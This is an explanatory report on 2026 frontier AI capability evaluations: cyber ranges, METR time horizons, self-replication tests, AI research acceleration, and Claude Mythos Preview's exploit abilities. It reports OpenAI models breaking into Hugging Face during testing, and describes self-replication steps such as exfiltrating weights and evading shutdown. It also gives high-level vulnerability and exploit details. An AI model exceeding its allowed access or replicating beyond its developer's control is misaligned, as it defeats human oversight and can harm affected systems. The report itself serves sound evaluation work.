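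Other unrealistic features may have made the attack harder. Zero Energy is small and has no real users or outdated systems, so an attacker can't get in through a careless employee or a forgotten old machine, as often happens at real companies. It also has no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. An ordinary company might well be easier to attack than Zero Energy, while one with a good security team might be much harder. AISI adds that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could each improve on its results.

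So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for these three OpenAI models, but it expects to test models from other developers. Until it does, the range cannot show whether Anthropic's or Google's best models are equally capable.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models Critical for hacking, one level above GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of High. AISI's outside test separated the models at the same point, which is useful support for a decision that OpenAI made largely on its own judgement.

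### One improvement on six measures

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented because Irregular also tested both models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from three suites. Atomic Challenges has 22 well-defined tasks in three areas, CyScenarioBench has the ten long hacking scenarios mentioned earlier, and FrontierCyber has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws.

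| Test | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Challenges, evasion | Irregular | 51% | 52% |
| Atomic Challenges, network attack simulation | Irregular | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, vulnerability research and exploitation | Irregular | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 15% | 38% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs | AISI | 0% | 100% |

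The measured improvement from Sol to Astra ranges from 1 to 100 percentage points depending on the test, so quoting a single accurate figure could make it look negligible or enormous. Much of this variation comes from the difficulty of the tests. Sol was already close to the maximum on two of the three Atomic areas, so Astra had little room to improve. Zero Energy has a single goal, and its difficulty happened to fall between the two models' abilities. CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber are probably the best guides to the size of the improvement, since neither model scored near the top or the bottom. On both, Astra succeeded a little more than twice as often as Sol.

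Models have quickly become able to solve scenario tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* introduced the company's first scenario suite in late 2025. At the time, models had nearly saturated its single-skill tests, but none that the company had tried could solve any of the new scenarios. Less than a year later, Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios in CyScenarioBench at least once.

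FrontierCyber also shows how unreliable difficulty labels can be. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it expects them to be. Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium and 17% of Hard, so these labels were almost no help in predicting its success. Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, doing better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any challenges in the top group, Elite. The tier names in AISI's CTF suite deserve similar caution, since a task that needs an expert isn't necessarily hard for a model.

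FrontierCyber's great advantage over a simulated network is that the flaws are real. Astra found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a widely deployed database system, in a common browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs code from web pages) and on an up-to-date mobile device. The database attack worked on the latest release at the time. Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so the browser attack alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's browser. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the organisations responsible.

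OpenAI's testing has also moved towards real software, as in the browser and operating-system attacks behind its Critical rating. This evidence is persuasive about one model but hard to use for comparing generations, because once a vendor fixes the flaws that a model found, a later model faces a different and harder target.

Internal tests can also go wrong in ways that affect the scores. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and took information from it. Any flags they recovered with that information did not measure their skill at the set tasks, though the break-in itself was alarming evidence of hacking ability.

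Outsiders can't easily repeat most of these tests, because Irregular keeps its tasks private and AISI tests models with safeguards that only the developer can switch off. The Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, a research group that does third-party evaluations, has published an open set of ranges in *AgentCyberRange* (2026). Other researchers can check its results, but developers might also train on the ranges, deliberately or not. In June 2026 the lab found that frontier models could exploit real flaws in web software and move through company-style networks, but were far from reliable at completing an attack. Their results varied widely from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after breaking in. The findings predate both Astra models, which have since completed a long attack in every finished run on Zero Energy.

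### Hardened targets and detection

Irregular concluded that malicious use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Critical rating, since both ways of reaching Critical require success against "hardened" systems or targets. AISI's results, including those on Zero Energy, a network it deliberately hardened, support the rating.

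The disagreement is partly about the word "hardened". Irregular's "fully hardened" seems to set a higher standard than OpenAI's "hardened", but neither company defines its standard precisely. The tests also measure different things. A network can be compromised through the way its parts are connected, even if all its software is sound, whereas many FrontierCyber challenges require the model to defeat a single product. Astra could therefore take over a carefully built network and still fail against the best-protected individual systems. But on whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, AISI gives a more confident answer than Irregular.

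The evidence of progress is weakest for avoiding detection. Evasion was the only part of Irregular's testing where Astra was essentially no better than Sol. The models in *AgentCyberRange* could get past some defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs when the defences were active. Models were not penalised for setting off alarms on AISI's first two ranges, and nobody was there to respond to alarms on Zero Energy.

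Irregular's evasion score comes from one area of a 22-task suite, so it may not capture a real improvement. Both Astra models succeeded on Zero Energy despite its automatic endpoint protection, which suggests that simple defences won't stop them. A security team that notices an intruder can do much more than such software, for example by disconnecting machines or changing passwords during the attack. In April 2026 AISI said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response, which would test models against that kind of defence directly.

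## Measuring how long and how independently models can work

The Astra models took over Zero Energy without human help, but a result on one simulated network can't be used to compare models that do different kinds of work or came out years apart. The most widely cited scale for such comparisons is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, mainly for software work, and AISI has adapted it for hacking. Independence matters because a model that can work alone for days could carry out an attack or a research project with no skilled person directing it, while a model that needs skilled help at every step adds little for people who lack that skill.

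### From timed experts to a fitted curve

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks as fast as they can. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the model. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average suited to quantities that differ by multiples. If two experts took one hour and four hours, the task length would be two hours. If nobody attempted the task, or nobody succeeded, METR usually relies on an expert's estimate.

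METR then picks a scaffold using a small practice set and gives the model six separate attempts at every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers check the attempts for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the work. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The logarithm puts tasks of one second and tasks of 20 hours on the same scale, so that going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from one hour to two. The formula that METR uses is equivalent to

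P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. Then β = 0.6 / ln 2 ≈ 0.866, and the 80% horizon is 16 × (1/4)^(1/0.866), or about 3.2 hours. On the same curve, the model has a 92% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a 64-hour task.

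In this example, the 50% time horizon is therefore five times as long as the 80% horizon for the same model. The 50% figure is more relevant to someone who can easily discard failures, and the 80% figure to someone who has to depend on the result. The two figures aren't independent evidence, because both come from the same two fitted numbers. METR (2026) notes that if a model improves on very long tasks, the fitted curve can become shallower and the 80% horizon can fall.

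A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take human experts, though people often take it to be how long the model can keep working. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon does not mean an even chance on each one. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from experts who start each task without any background on it, as a new employee or freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

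### METR's series and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table combines some of those estimates, from *Time Horizon 1.1*, with METR's later figures for two stronger models.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
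| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The horizon grows rapidly in every trend METR draws, but the rate depends on the period and the tasks. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every 196 days, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. For models since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days on the new task suite, or about sevenfold growth a year, compared with 165 days on the old suite. For models since 2024, it is 89 days on the new suite, or about 17-fold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered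 the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

The suite has very few tasks at the lengths that now matter most. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, none takes more than 30 hours, and METR timed people on just five of those 31. To locate a model's 50% point, testers need tasks that the model fails about half the time, so easy tasks contribute almost nothing, however many there are. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so METR could hardly tell the two models apart with this suite.

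Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the suite contained few long tasks.

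### How far the estimates depend on the analysis

METR also made a mistake in fitting the curves. Until March 3, 2026, its calculation penalized steep slopes (a common technique called regularization), which made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The January estimates in the table predate the correction, so the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks slightly smaller than it was.

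More surprisingly, models occasionally fail very short tasks that should be trivial, and the logistic curve has to become shallower to fit those failures. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

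A few tasks can matter just as much. Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems such as speeding up a program or repairing a damaged model. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop is noise from a small sample.

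The human times are uncertain too. By METR's analysis, 80% of individual experts' times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. In any noisy list, the longest tasks' lengths are likely to be overestimated, and correcting for this might cut the best models' horizons by around 30%. However, METR calculates task lengths without the people who failed or gave up, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The net effect of the two corrections is uncertain.

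ErnestScribbler also found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every task length by the same amount changes every model's horizon by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time too. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, the long tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test this with public data.

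Successive doublings of the time horizon can represent different amounts of progress, even if the estimated doubling time is accurate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the relation between how long tasks take humans and how difficult they are for 26 AI systems, without assuming that it is linear. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was already above it, so some of the growth between them probably took relatively little improvement in ability. The growth since then can't be explained this way.

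### METR's longer suite

On November 20, 2026, METR published a replacement for the saturated suite, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents the new suite, focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and concludes that these are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which works out to about tenfold a year.

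METR solved the shortage of long tasks partly by relying more on estimates of how long humans take, which now make up most of the human times in the new suite. This is understandable, since timing several experts on a week-long task takes weeks of skilled work. But it makes a time horizon of a working week much less certain than the one-hour horizon METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rapid growth in time horizons is easier to believe, because the old suite and AISI's separate hacking tests also showed it.

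METR also added tasks with no automatic way to check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models made some progress on this task, with METR rating Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has too few of these judgement tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving on them.

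Training probably explains much of the contrast. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in coding and mathematics, and these tasks are also the easiest to put in a test. A time horizon measured on them will tend to overstate what models can do in work where success is slow or difficult to judge. METR found something similar in earlier research, where models scored substantially lower when people graded the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

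### AISI's hacking horizons

AISI applies the same method to its short hacking tasks, but emphasises 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in text before answering.

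The difference matters a great deal for planning defences. Over 12 months, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 (2^(12/8)), while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9 (2^(12/4.7)). A 16-minute horizon would grow to 45 minutes after a year at the slower rate and to just over an hour and a half at the faster one. After two years, it would reach about 2 hours or 9 hours, respectively.

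AISI fitted its trend to only a few models, but its February estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. METR's data on software tasks gave 4.2 months for a similar period, also at 80%. The two organisations use different tasks, so their agreement is good evidence that horizons were doubling in under half a year.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration or a one-off jump, because even its longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours, was too easy for them. The harder cyber ranges it has built since are better tests of a whole attack, but there are too few of them to provide the spread of task lengths needed to estimate a time horizon.

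### Self-replication

A model could have a very long time horizon and still be unable to keep itself running without its developer. Developers and AISI therefore test separately for self-replication, which Shevlane and colleagues called self-proliferation. A model that can replicate itself could continue to act after its developer withdrew permission, and might be difficult to stop.

AISI's RepliBench, from April 2025, is the best-known public test of self-replication. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four parts of the process: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, copying model weights out of a secured system, installing a working copy elsewhere, and keeping that copy running. The strongest of the five models AISI tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions.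 The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that many providers require and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time.

Success on individual stages overstates a model's chance of completing the whole task. If a model had an 80% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four 41% of the time. A pass@10 standard is also generous here, since a security team that noticed one failed attempt would probably tighten its controls.

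AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. All of these results predate the 2026 models, which are far better at hacking. That should help most with stealing weights and spreading between machines, but it is less clear how much it helps with earning money or passing an identity check. The Hugging Face break-in is strong evidence that models can get out of an isolated system, but it doesn't show whether a copy could support itself afterwards.

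### Tests of AI research

Tests of AI research ability inform the thresholds that developers set for models that could speed up AI development. METR warns that calculating this speed-up from a model's time horizon is complicated, because a researcher who gives a model a task also spends time writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing some of the work by hand. A model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks could save a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot, but it could waste time if they are hard to spot.

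METR is therefore trying to measure the saving directly. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

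Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than asking researchers how much time they think they save. However, the pilot compares two models and has no group working without AI, so 1.8 is the gain from one model generation to the next. It also covers only one optimisation task with a measurable result, the kind of work that suits current models best.

Models look less capable when tested on ordinary office research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. An index can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to whether the best one is good enough for a particular job.

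### Measurements inside AI companies

Developers can see how their models perform on real research that outsiders cannot observe. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggested.

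OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, on November 18, 2026. It estimated that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks from its researchers that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

These results imply a 50% horizon of about two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra on METR's new suite, a roughly fifteenfold gap. Part of the gap probably comes from how each organisation counts human time. METR's experts are new to a task, whereas OpenAI's employees already know their code and would finish the same work sooner, so it counts as a shorter task at OpenAI. Real tasks are also messier, and some depend on knowledge that nobody has written down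 for the model.

The OpenAI and METR results may be closer in growth rate than in level. If the success rate at OpenAI falls with task length at the slope used in the earlier example, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon doubled about 1.75 times, or once every four months. That would be close to METR's trend, but the estimate depends on the slope, which OpenAI's figures don't establish. As models improve, researchers may also give them harder tasks of the same length, which would make the success rate understate the progress.

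In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the familiar charts mislead. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate horizons at 80% reliability. Faisal gives these as 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR-based estimates predict.

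This seriously challenges forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as if they described ordinary work. But METR's figures in the comparison are extrapolated from a general capability index, because its older suite could not measure the latest models. Some internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, and even a few of those could sharply lower an 80% horizon. Naam's evidence is more persuasive about the size of the gap today than about how fast it will close.

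METR has had the closest outside look at how AI affects a developer's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

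Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main calculation, which used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which might mean that earlier index scores understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

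An index shows how fast models are improving but not why. METR tentatively judged that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. One of Anthropic's tests for its AI research threshold is progress at twice the earlier rate, so an estimate of 1.9 with such a wide interval can't show whether the company has met that test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

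Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

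The findings at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may both be right. The companies may use AI differently, and each index has its own mix of benchmarks. Google's figures also show that AI can take over a large share of the coding before progress visibly speeds up, possibly because people are still the bottleneck in choosing experiments and checking results. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. That may reflect a real change since October, but his remark is much weaker evidence than a new measurement on the same index would be.

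## How large a jump Claude Mythos Preview was

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it described the model as "a leap" in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the work.

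This restriction makes sense only if Mythos Preview could do something dangerous that widely available models couldn't. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, also for release to a small set of companies. A US executive order on models with strong hacking abilities followed.

### Finding flaws and building exploits

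Anthropic's claim covers both finding vulnerabilities and building exploits for them. Building an exploit usually means getting past defences designed to prevent exploitation. An attacker needs both abilities to use a new flaw, but a defender can often fix a flaw without exploiting it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that is hard to find but not very useful to an attacker. FFmpeg, a widely used video library, divides each frame into numbered slices and records in a table which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, which it uses to mean "no slice", but the slice counter has no such limit. If a frame has 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, the last one is also numbered 65,535, and the program writes outside its allotted memory. People and automated tests had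 missed this flaw for 16 years, but Anthropic thinks it would be difficult to use it to do more than crash the program.

The evidence for a leap is strongest for exploits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, though not with a different flaw each time. *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the hacking results in the system card, reports that nearly all of the model's successes on a similar Firefox test relied on the same two bugs.

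Two academic benchmarks published in May 2026 cover far more flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code on 21 of them. Only one other model on the leaderboard did this, on two flaws and with a proprietary scaffold. ExploitGym has 898 known flaws and allows two hours for each. With the usual security defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Anthropic supported the development of both benchmarks and ran its own models on them, but ExploitBench's designers checked the results.

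Skill at exploiting known flaws matters because attackers can study a security patch to learn what was wrong with the old version, and many users are slow to install patches. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws. Anthropic also tested it on 21 patches for the core of Windows, without giving it the source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview could crash the system with 18 of the flaws and produced eight distinct exploits, the slowest in about 5.7 hours.

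### Epoch AI's cyber index

For its June 2026 review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Averaging the scores would be misleading, because the benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. Epoch instead used all the scores together to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale.

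Epoch first adjusted some scores. ExploitGym's designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could be exploited in the required way, so Epoch counted 65%, or about 584 flaws, as a perfect score. On that scale, Mythos Preview scored 27% and Opus 4.6 just under 3%. Epoch found that its results did not depend much on exactly where it set the perfect score.

Scores on the index had risen in roughly a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so it reached in April a score expected around November. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap slightly, but the best estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is more than twice that of GPT-5.5's.

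Much of that lead comes from a few difficult tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges and SCONE-bench. SCONE-bench is Anthropic's own test of stealing from smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency. Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation, so the index is good evidence of a jump in building exploits but provides little evidence about finding flaws.

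Many people had concluded that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equal. Some were comparing GPT-5.5 with the weaker early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Others used the stronger checkpoint, but on benchmarks where both models were already close to the highest achievable score. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets a description of a known flaw and has to crash the program. Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5, but Epoch thinks mistakes in the benchmark leave very little room for either model to score higher.

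The size of the jump also depends on which skill is tested. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), points out that the benchmarks on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appear equal mostly cover general hacking or known bugs. The security company XBOW found Mythos Preview substantially better at finding flaws in websites when both models had to work from the code alone. It also found GPT-5.5 much cheaper and probably the better choice for most purposes. A customer could therefore reasonably regard the models as equals even though Mythos Preview was much more dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

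### Did it find flaws that other models couldn't?

When Epoch wrote its review, there was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations were reporting. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities reported was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

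Anthropic's partners also reported large increases in the number of flaws they found. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic stated that the partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found, compared with 22 from its earlier work with Opus 4.6.

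The size of the jump is hard to judge because spending rose at the same time. Anthropic ran its scaffold about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. One run, which cost less than $50, found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running the system. Glasswing also paid for a very large number of runs. If one run in a thousand finds a particular flaw, a team that can afford 100 runs has about a 10% chance of finding it, while a team that can afford 3,000 runs of the same model has about a 95% chance.

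Firefox's security fixes offer a rough way to separate the effect of the new model from that of the scaffold. They rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when Mozilla was using Opus 4.6 with a new scaffold, and to 423 in April. Wiblin concludes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the scaffold and the new model both made a large difference. This seems right, although Mozilla may also have searched harder in April.

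AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, produced the best-known evidence that weaker models could do the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, but only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

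This task was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had completed. Mythos Preview had to search whole projects, while AISLE gave the small models the right piece of code and, for OpenBSD, a hint about the type of error. Most of the small models also reported a flaw in FreeBSD's code after it had been fixed, so they would have produced many false alarms in a real search. The security company Semgrep later gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and other models the correct files without hints, and none found either flaw.

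AISLE's experiment was also weak evidence about exploits, because the models it tested only described how an attack might work. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the flaw left room for only about 300, so the model split the attack across 15 requests. None of the small models proposed this. Fort acknowledges that this kind of invention sets Mythos Preview apart.

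The hardest result for Anthropic to explain came from curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer reported that the model had claimed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives and the fifth was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, and Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview was significantly better than those tools.

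Epoch took this to mean that earlier tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could find. That may be true, but many vulnerabilities remained. Fort later wrote that AISLE's system had discovered six more in curl after the Mythos scan, and in October Stenberg announced a release fixing one high-severity flaw and 21 lesser ones. Some of these may be in newer code. Still, a good system built around other models seems to have done better on curl than a single Mythos Preview scan. Someone outside the curl team ran that scan, and nobody has published its cost, so a longer search might have done better.

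Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. It saw the new model's main advantages as fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real, so getting better at building exploits could make a model's search for flaws more productive even if it were no better at spotting them.

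### The charge of hype

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the affair within days. NewsX quotes his reply to a post by AISLE: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion". AISLE's experiment can't support such a sweeping verdict because it didn't test whether any model could find the flaws unaided or build a working exploit. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who advises AISLE, also rejected the idea that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it wouldn't explain in detail.

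In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, was more cautious. He thought the model was probably less dangerous than Anthropic suggested, and noted that outsiders couldn't test it or tell how much people had helped it. But he did not conclude that governments should ignore it, and argued that if the public can't distinguish a real warning from marketing, someone independent of the company needs to be able to check.

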